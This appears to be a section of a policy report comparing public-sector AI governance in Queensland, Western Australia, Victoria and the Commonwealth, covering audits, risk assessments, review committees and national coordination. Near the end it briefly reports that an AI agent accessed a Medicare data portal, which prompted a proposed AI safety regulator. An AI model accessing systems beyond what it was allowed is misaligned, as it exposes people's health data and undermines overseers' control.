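Queensland seems to have planned stronger controls. iTnews' *Mandatory AI and automated decision risk reviews to land in Queensland* reported in 2024 that projects would soon face external reviews as well as internal assessments. In September 2025 the auditors found that the state still had no central body to oversee high-risk systems.

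### What the Queensland auditors found

The Queensland Audit Office examined the policy itself and two AI systems that the Department of Transport and Main Roads uses.

One was QChat, a generative AI assistant that the state built for its own public servants. Between February 2024 and June 2025, 18,950 people used it, about 3,000 of them in the transport department. The auditors found that the department had no arrangements for overseeing QChat and had not done a full ethical risk assessment. The department had access to a dashboard on how staff used the tool but did not use it for monitoring. Few staff had taken the training. The customer services department, which runs QChat and also writes the AI policy, held separate data on content safety that it had not shared with the agencies using the tool.

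The other system uses cameras to detect drivers on their phones and people not wearing seatbelts properly, much like the NSW program. Here the department had better controls, including weekly checks of the AI's results against human judgements. The figures for 2024 show how much the human reviewers filtered out:

| Stage | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million |
| Assessments reviewed by staff at the company that runs the system | 2.7 million |
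| Possible offences reviewed by the Queensland Revenue Office | 137,000 |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 |

The company's reviewers therefore rejected about 95% of the images the AI passed to them, and the revenue office, where two people look at each case, rejected roughly 17% of the rest. This is decent evidence that the Queensland reviewers don't simply accept the AI's results. However, the 95% rate is partly deliberate, because the company reviews a large number of images while the AI's accuracy improves.

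Even so, the department had not done a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras. Both systems predated the policy, which explains some of the delay, but the policy had been in force for a year. The department also had no central record of its AI systems.

The auditors thought the policy was well designed but found problems with how the customer services department supported it. The department had not told agencies when or how often to do a FAIRA, or whether to do one for older systems. Some agencies found the FAIRA too complex for low-risk uses. They could use their own ethical framework instead, but had no guidance on what it should contain. The department also knew little about how agencies were using AI, because its regular reporting on digital systems did not cover AI.

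The audit examined only one department closely as a user of AI, so it is weak evidence about hospitals, schools or the police. The auditors assessed how well agencies managed ethical risks, but did not judge whether the two systems were ethical.

Four of the seven recommendations were for the customer services department and two were for the transport department. The last was that every public sector body should assess the ethical risks of AI it uses or is developing. All three agencies that replied agreed with the recommendations addressed to them. In replies the Queensland Audit Office published, the transport department promised to complete a FAIRA for both systems by the end of 2025 and to improve its governance by March 2027. Queensland Treasury said it already required a FAIRA before introducing any AI product. The customer services department promised to introduce a shorter FAIRA for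 low-risk systems, make either the full or the shorter version compulsory, and use both to collect data on all AI use.

### The August 2026 changes in Queensland

The customer services department has kept most of those promises. The Queensland Government's *Artificial intelligence governance policy* (2026) requires agencies to apply all eight of Australia's AI Ethics Principles, whereas the old policy required them to evaluate only transparency and accountability. Agencies must also prepare a FAIRA "or an agreed equivalent", although the policy does not specify who has to agree. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the department now collects the data it promised, because the reporting requirements are in a document open only to Queensland Government employees.

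FAIRA LITE is a shorter version of FAIRA meant for trials and experiments. "LITE" stands for uses that are limited, informed and tested, and that exclude high risk. A system in full use still needs the ordinary FAIRA. The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment* (2026) gives the example of a three-month, $30,000 trial of a tool that simplifies the language of government documents.

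In Part A the team answers ten screening questions, including whether the system is public-facing, affects human rights or vulnerable people, operates in a field such as health, education or law enforcement, or makes decisions without human oversight. If any answer is "yes" or "maybe", the team should use the full FAIRA. Otherwise it goes to Part B, where it names an accountable officer and explains the trial's purpose, limits, data protection and testing. FAIRA LITE is optional, and an agency can use its own risk process for a low-risk trial if it aligns with the FAIRA.

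The form should save time on harmless experiments. Its screening questions are strict, perhaps too strict for some ordinary office tools. But nobody outside the agency has to check the answers, a weakness the form shares with the full FAIRA.

Queensland has no known public register of AI systems, but some departments publish statements voluntarily. The Queensland Fire Department's *AI transparency statement* (2026) discloses that staff have used QChat since May 2025 and that the department does not use AI for automated decision-making. The Queensland Department of State Development has published a description of how it approves and monitors AI.

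### Western Australia

The Western Australian Government's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) uses content from NSW and the Commonwealth's industry department, and credits both. The state published the policy in March 2024 and updated it in June 2025. It covers all AI and binds the public sector, including the police and state-owned trading enterprises. Local councils and universities don't have to follow it, although the government encourages them to.

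The policy still contains two strict rules like those NSW dropped in July 2026. Staff must consider whether a solution without AI would achieve the same result, and AI-based decisions must always be open to human review and intervention.

Agencies apply the policy through Western Australia's AI Assurance Framework, a self-assessment. iTnews' *WA agencies made to check AI and automated decision tools' risks* reported that the first version required agencies to assess existing systems as well as new ones, and that it covered rules-based automation and ready-made commercial tools. The NSW scheme at the time was narrower on existing systems and commercial tools.

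The 2025 version applies to "non-trivial" systems that use AI or automated decision-making. It sensibly excludes everyday features such as predictive text, but it also excludes "online workflows". Some NSW officials used a similar label for automated decision-making. A Western Australian official who did the same could wrongly conclude that a system like the one behind the Revenue NSW garnishee orders needs no assessment.

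Each project's lead completes the self-assessment online. The agency's AI Accountable Officer, an executive responsible for overseeing its AI, must then approve the assessment. Agencies had until 19 September 2025 to nominate this officer. The agency should repeat the assessment after planning, after testing, before launch, once the system is running, and before any major change.

In Western Australia, a project goes to the state's AI Advisory Board if its residual risk is mid-range or higher, it costs more than $5 million, or it has money from the state's Digital Capability Fund. These are essentially the 2022 NSW thresholds, and as in NSW, the agency judges how well its own safeguards work. The WA Government (2025) template partly fixes this weakness by also requiring review of any project that falls into a listed high-risk category or sends sensitive government information offshore, however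 good its safeguards are. The categories include biometric systems, recruitment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

The board consists of experts from inside and outside government. Its advice is not binding, and the WA Government lets agencies continue with a project while the board reviews it. An agency could therefore start using a system before it gets the board's advice.

Information from the completed assessments goes into an AI Register, which the WA Government's *Artificial Intelligence governance toolkit for WA public sector entities* describes as a collated list of AI uses in the public sector. No public version of the register is known.

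### Trialling the same tool in three states

| | Victoria | Queensland | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Administrative Guideline (2024) | AI governance policy (2024, revised 2026) | AI policy and Western Australia's AI Assurance Framework (2024, revised 2025) |
| AI covered | Generative AI only | All AI | All AI, plus automated decision-making |
| Who must follow it | Public service bodies and public entities | Departments and statutory bodies | Public sector agencies, police and state-owned trading enterprises |
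| What triggers an assessment | Approving a tool; OVIC expects further privacy and security checks | Evaluating any AI system | Any non-trivial system, with an exemption for contained experiments |
| Who reviews it | The agency | The agency | The AI Accountable Officer, then the AI Advisory Board for riskier, costly or centrally funded projects |
| What is published | No known register | No known register; some voluntary statements | No known public version of the AI Register |

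Suppose ten policy officers want to spend three months trying a commercial AI tool that summarises internal documents, and the supplier hosts it in Australia.

In Victoria, the officers' agency must first complete privacy, cyber security and legal assessments and approve the tool. OVIC would also expect staff training and a plan for handling incidents. The trial can then start without outside review. Officers who don't want to wait could try a public tool on published documents, once the agency has assessed the security risks. In one example the Victorian Government accepts, an official has a tool summarise a 500-page think tank report, checks the pages it cites, and warns colleagues not to rely on the summary.

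The Queensland team would start with Part A of FAIRA LITE. It could probably answer "no" to most of its questions, but one is whether the output involves data regulated by law. Privacy and public records laws apply to many internal documents, so if the team read this question literally, it would answer "yes" and have to do a full FAIRA. The form's introduction is less strict and excludes such output only if it has had no legal review, so getting legal advice first might be enough. Someone must also check each summary before it goes to another team, even within the same department. If the department later adopts the tool, it needs a full FAIRA or an agreed equivalent.

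The Western Australian team cannot use the exemption for experiments because the exemption does not cover software from an outside supplier. The project lead completes the self-assessment and the AI Accountable Officer approves it. If all the residual risks are low and no other threshold applies, the team needs no further review.

If the tool is Microsoft 365 Copilot, the team can take most of its answers from a completed self-assessment published by the WA Government (2025), which lists summarising documents among Copilot's purposes. The accompanying guidance recommends starting with a small trial, training the users and checking folder permissions, because Copilot can find any document its user is allowed to open. Copying the form saves work, but a team that does so may not think hard about its own use. For several safeguards, including staff training, the form lists the limitations as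 "none", which is hard to believe.

The requirements become stricter if officials use the summaries to help decide, for example, who gets a government benefit. Victorian staff should not use the tool for the assessment itself, and OVIC expects them to be careful even with a summary. In Queensland, the possible effect on vulnerable people would probably rule out FAIRA LITE. The Western Australian team could no longer rely on the Copilot answers, which apply only if the tool plays no part in decisions. Access to essential services is on the high-risk list, so the project would go to the AI Advisory Board, but the team could keep using the tool in the meantime.

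## How do the states and the Commonwealth coordinate their rules?

Each government writes its own AI rules, and ministers try to keep them roughly consistent through the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (DDMM). Its main result on AI so far is the National assurance framework of June 2024, a shared statement of good practice that has no legal force. The Commonwealth has more detailed rules, but only for its own agencies.

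### The ministers' meeting

The *Terms of Reference* for the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (DDMM) give one seat each to the Commonwealth, every state and territory, and New Zealand. The Commonwealth minister chairs. Ministers should meet every quarter and decide by consensus "wherever possible". The terms expressly provide for a majority decision only when ministers nominate projects for a national data-sharing program. The DDMM reports to National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets the state premiers and territory chief ministers.

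The DDMM's terms give it no power to make law or to penalise a government that ignores an agreement. The Commonwealth minister who chairs it cannot give orders to state agencies. A state minister who agrees to something there must still persuade colleagues in their own government to issue a policy or pass an Act, and that government or a later one can drop it.

In June 2023, ministers at the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2023) agreed to work towards a nationally consistent approach to the safe and ethical use of AI by governments. Their September 2023 communiqué added principles committing them to collaborate and align their approaches.

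A working group chaired by the Commonwealth and NSW then drafted the text. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2024), which advises the Commonwealth on technology, the group used the 2022 NSW framework as its baseline. Ministers agreed an initial version in Sydney on 23 February 2024, and in the DDMM's communiqué they described it as including "common assurance processes". The version they released in Darwin on 21 June leaves the processes to each government. This may be only a change of wording, but the final text is much looser than the February phrase suggests. In the DDMM's Darwin communiqué, ministers committed to both "flexibility" and continued collaboration.

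### What the framework contains

The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) begins with five "cornerstones", the arrangements that a government should consider having in place so that it can check its AI properly:

- Governance: agencies adapt their existing decision-making structures so that leaders know which uses of AI they answer for. Policy or business areas take the lead, and technologists support them.
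- Data governance: agencies keep their data accurate, reliable and representative, and make clear who is responsible for it.
- A risk-based approach: agencies assess each use separately and review the risks as a system moves from design to testing to operation. For high-risk settings, governments should consider an oversight body, which can be internal or external.
- Standards: governments follow recognised AI standards where practical, including ISO 38507, the one Queensland refers to.
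- Procurement: buyers consider who is accountable under the contract, what information they can see and what proof of testing the supplier must give. They also consider whether the supplier could help if an incident needed investigating.

The framework then lists practices for putting each of Australia's AI Ethics Principles into effect. For reliability and safety, there are five: using suitable data, running a pilot, testing, monitoring, and being ready to switch the system off quickly and safely if nobody can fix a problem. To be ready for that, a hospital would need a way to keep treating patients without the system. Under transparency, governments should tell people who may be affected that they are using AI, and should keep a register of its uses, purposes and limitations. The framework does not require the register to be public. Under contestability, governments should explain how to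 challenge an outcome and provide timely human review.

Under the framework, governments "will" comply with privacy, discrimination and administrative law, which already applied to them. Most of the other provisions use "should", with a few exceptions, such as a statement that governments "must" make sure someone flags and addresses incorrect outputs. The framework leaves each government to choose its own risk tool and to decide which projects need outside review and whether its rules are compulsory.

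### Flexibility and its costs

In their joint statement *National Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Gallagher, Husic and Dib (2024) promised both consistency and flexibility. Katy Gallagher, the federal finance minister, said people should be able to live anywhere in Australia "without anticipating operational differences between governments' use of AI".

The states' rules still differ. In NSW, an expert committee must review any AI system that the state's tool rates high-risk, however good its safeguards are. A Queensland or Victorian agency could introduce the same system without any outside review. People's protection therefore depends partly on which state they live in.

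Flexibility still has advantages. Since the Darwin meeting, NSW has redesigned its assessment tool and replaced its ethics policy without needing eight other governments to agree first. A binding framework that required consensus would probably also have been limited to what the most reluctant government could accept.

Detailed national rules can fail. The Commonwealth passed the Data Availability and Transparency Act in 2022 to get governments to share more data, but nobody has shared any data under it. According to the September 2026 communiqué of the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (DDMM), a statutory review attributed the Act's failure to its complexity and prescriptive design.

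The cost to suppliers is harder to judge because no known estimate exists. A company that sells one tool to four governments may have to help with four assessments. Many of the questions are about the product itself, such as how the supplier tested it and where it stores data. Governments could share one set of answers to those questions and still judge their own uses separately.

State and Commonwealth contracts for AI may become more alike even if ministers don't act. The DTA has written model AI clauses, which are optional even for Commonwealth agencies. In *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) expect other customers to follow the clauses at least in part.

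Ministers can agree on specifics when they need to. In February 2026, they chose common technical standards for digital driver licences and proof of age cards, although each government can decide when to start (Data and Digital Ministers Meeting, 2026). Digital licences need common standards so that other states' systems can read them. AI assessments have no such technical reason to match, which probably explains part of the difference.

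### The Commonwealth's rules for its own agencies

Version 2.0 of the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. It binds federal departments and many other federal agencies, but not the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies.

An agency first checks whether a proposed use is in scope, using criteria in the appendices, starting with the Australian Government's *Appendix A*. A use is in scope if it could cause more than insignificant harm, would materially influence administrative decisions, or would use personal, sensitive or classified information. It is also in scope if the public might deal directly with the AI, or be significantly affected by it, without human review. The policy is meant to exclude incidental uses, such as grammar checks in ordinary office software.

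The Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment* sets out the duties for in-scope uses. The agency must enter the use in an internal register and complete an impact assessment before deployment. It can use its own process instead of the DTA's tool if that process gives the same risk rating or a higher one. If the inherent risk (what NSW calls intrinsic risk) is high, a board or senior executive must oversee the use. After deciding to deploy, the agency must report the use to the DTA and then review it at least once a year.

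The DTA should therefore learn about every deployed use with high inherent risk, even if safeguards have lowered the residual risk. But it learns about a use only after the agency has decided to go ahead.

Most of these duties are only now taking effect. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) set 15 June 2026 as the start date for the first new requirement and December 2026 for the rest. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses they have not yet assessed. It is too early to know how well agencies comply.

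The little evidence from before version 2.0 is not very encouraging. Poole (2026), the DTA's deputy head, told a forum of audit committee chairs that the national auditor had found AI governance at the Australian Taxation Office only partly effective. She thought the tax office was in many ways ahead of most agencies, because its arrangements were at least mature enough to audit.

The Commonwealth has gone further on leadership than NSW, which resisted the idea of a chief AI officer for the state. iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* (2025) reports that Gallagher said every federal department and agency would have to appoint a chief AI officer at senior executive level by July 2026.

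### Two AI review committees

In June 2026 the Commonwealth also set up an AI Review Committee, which has the same name as the one in NSW. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the Commonwealth committee's members and remit, and the committee had held its first meeting by mid-July.

| | NSW committee | Federal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Which new uses it considers | Those that the state's tool rates high or critical | Those with high residual risk, and those the agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel |
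| Role after incidents | None in its published description | Can review a serious incident once the agency has finished its own response |
| Members | Twelve, mostly from outside government | Six, all from the Commonwealth |
| Chair | A university professor and former Human Rights Commissioner | The head of the DTA |
| Power | Advice only | Advice only |

The federal committee's first trigger, residual risk, depends on how an agency judges its own safeguards, a weakness that NSW removed in January 2026. The second trigger helps only if the agency recognises that its project is sensitive or unusual. Digital NSW tells agencies they must refer high-risk and critical-risk systems, but the Australian Government's *About the AI Review Committee* describes what the federal committee advises on without stating that agencies must refer anything to it.

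The federal model's power to examine incidents is an advantage, because a committee that sees only plans never finds out which of its concerns were justified.

Poole described the federal committee's advice as independent. It is independent of the agency proposing the system, and one member, the Privacy Commissioner, regulates agencies. But all the members come from within the Commonwealth, and officials may find it harder than outsiders to tell a colleague's department that its project is a bad idea.

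Neither committee can stop a project, and neither can Western Australia's board. But under the terms of reference in the WA Government's *AI Advisory Board* (2025), the board regularly updates a council of directors general, the officials who run state departments. Agencies may take optional advice more seriously if other senior officials hear about it.

### How rules spread

Some of the borrowing between governments is well documented. Western Australia credits NSW in its policy. The national framework lists the 2022 NSW framework among its sources, and InnovationAus' *Ministers agree to national AI framework for government* reported in February 2024 that the national framework was based on the NSW one.

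Ideas later moved the other way, when NSW replaced its own five principles with the eight national ones in July 2026. NSW plainly took over the national list, but it is less clear that the 2024 agreement was the reason, because the list had been available since 2019. The same eight principles give Queensland's FAIRA its structure, and the ACT Government's *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft* also arranges its questions under them. (The ACT is the territory that contains Canberra.)

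Other similarities are weaker evidence that one government borrowed from another. The federal committee shares a name and an advisory role with the older NSW committee, but there is no known document in which the Commonwealth credits NSW for the idea. The residual-risk trigger resembles the 2022 NSW test, but it could equally have come from the Commonwealth's own earlier work. *Internal review and next steps*, part of an assessment framework that the Australian Government piloted, already called for agencies to consider an external review if a high residual risk remained. Queensland's policy and the national framework both mention ISO 38507, but any government can draw on an international standard.

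Governments also tend to copy rules that the original government then changes. Western Australia still uses referral thresholds close to those NSW adopted in 2022, although NSW has since changed its own twice. The national framework still cites the 2022 NSW instrument as its example of a self-assessment. Ministers intended to put lessons from each government into later versions of the framework, but there is no known second version.

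### What ministers have decided since Darwin

The DDMM's later decisions on AI have been modest and more about using AI than checking it. In February 2025, ministers agreed only to look for ways to collaborate on "emerging technologies" (Data and Digital Ministers Meeting, 2025). The DDMM's August 2025 communiqué lists, under productivity and efficiency, an agreement to hold a workshop to help the public sector adopt AI. In February 2026, ministers made emerging technologies, including AI, a standing agenda item.

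The September 2026 communiqué does not mention AI. Ministers may have discussed it without recording the discussion, but no known change to the national framework has yet come from having AI as a standing agenda item.

### The mandatory guardrails

When ministers released the national framework, the Commonwealth was also considering mandatory guardrails on testing, transparency and accountability for organisations across the economy that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. It consulted on ten proposed guardrails in September 2024, but in its National AI Plan of December 2025 it chose to rely mainly on existing laws. As of December 2026, no known law has put the guardrails into force.

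The Commonwealth has been working on other measures instead. iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office* reported plans for an office to coordinate regulation. In July 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reported a list of federal AI safety priorities and other matters under consideration, including a framework for automated decision-making. Such a framework could matter a good deal to the states if it offers a model for their own laws.

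More recently, the Commonwealth proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends that officials consider incident reporting but creates no new duty. If established, the regulator might eventually enforce something like the guardrails.

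This is awkward for NSW, which tied its review of gaps in state law to the guardrails. Waiting was reasonable in late 2024, when a national scheme seemed fairly close, but it is harder to defend now. Federal rules were also never likely to fill some of the gaps. For example, federal rules on high-risk AI would probably not settle whether an official who approves a batch of garnishee orders has exercised the judgement that the state's Fines Act requires. NSW could review that question without waiting for the Commonwealth.
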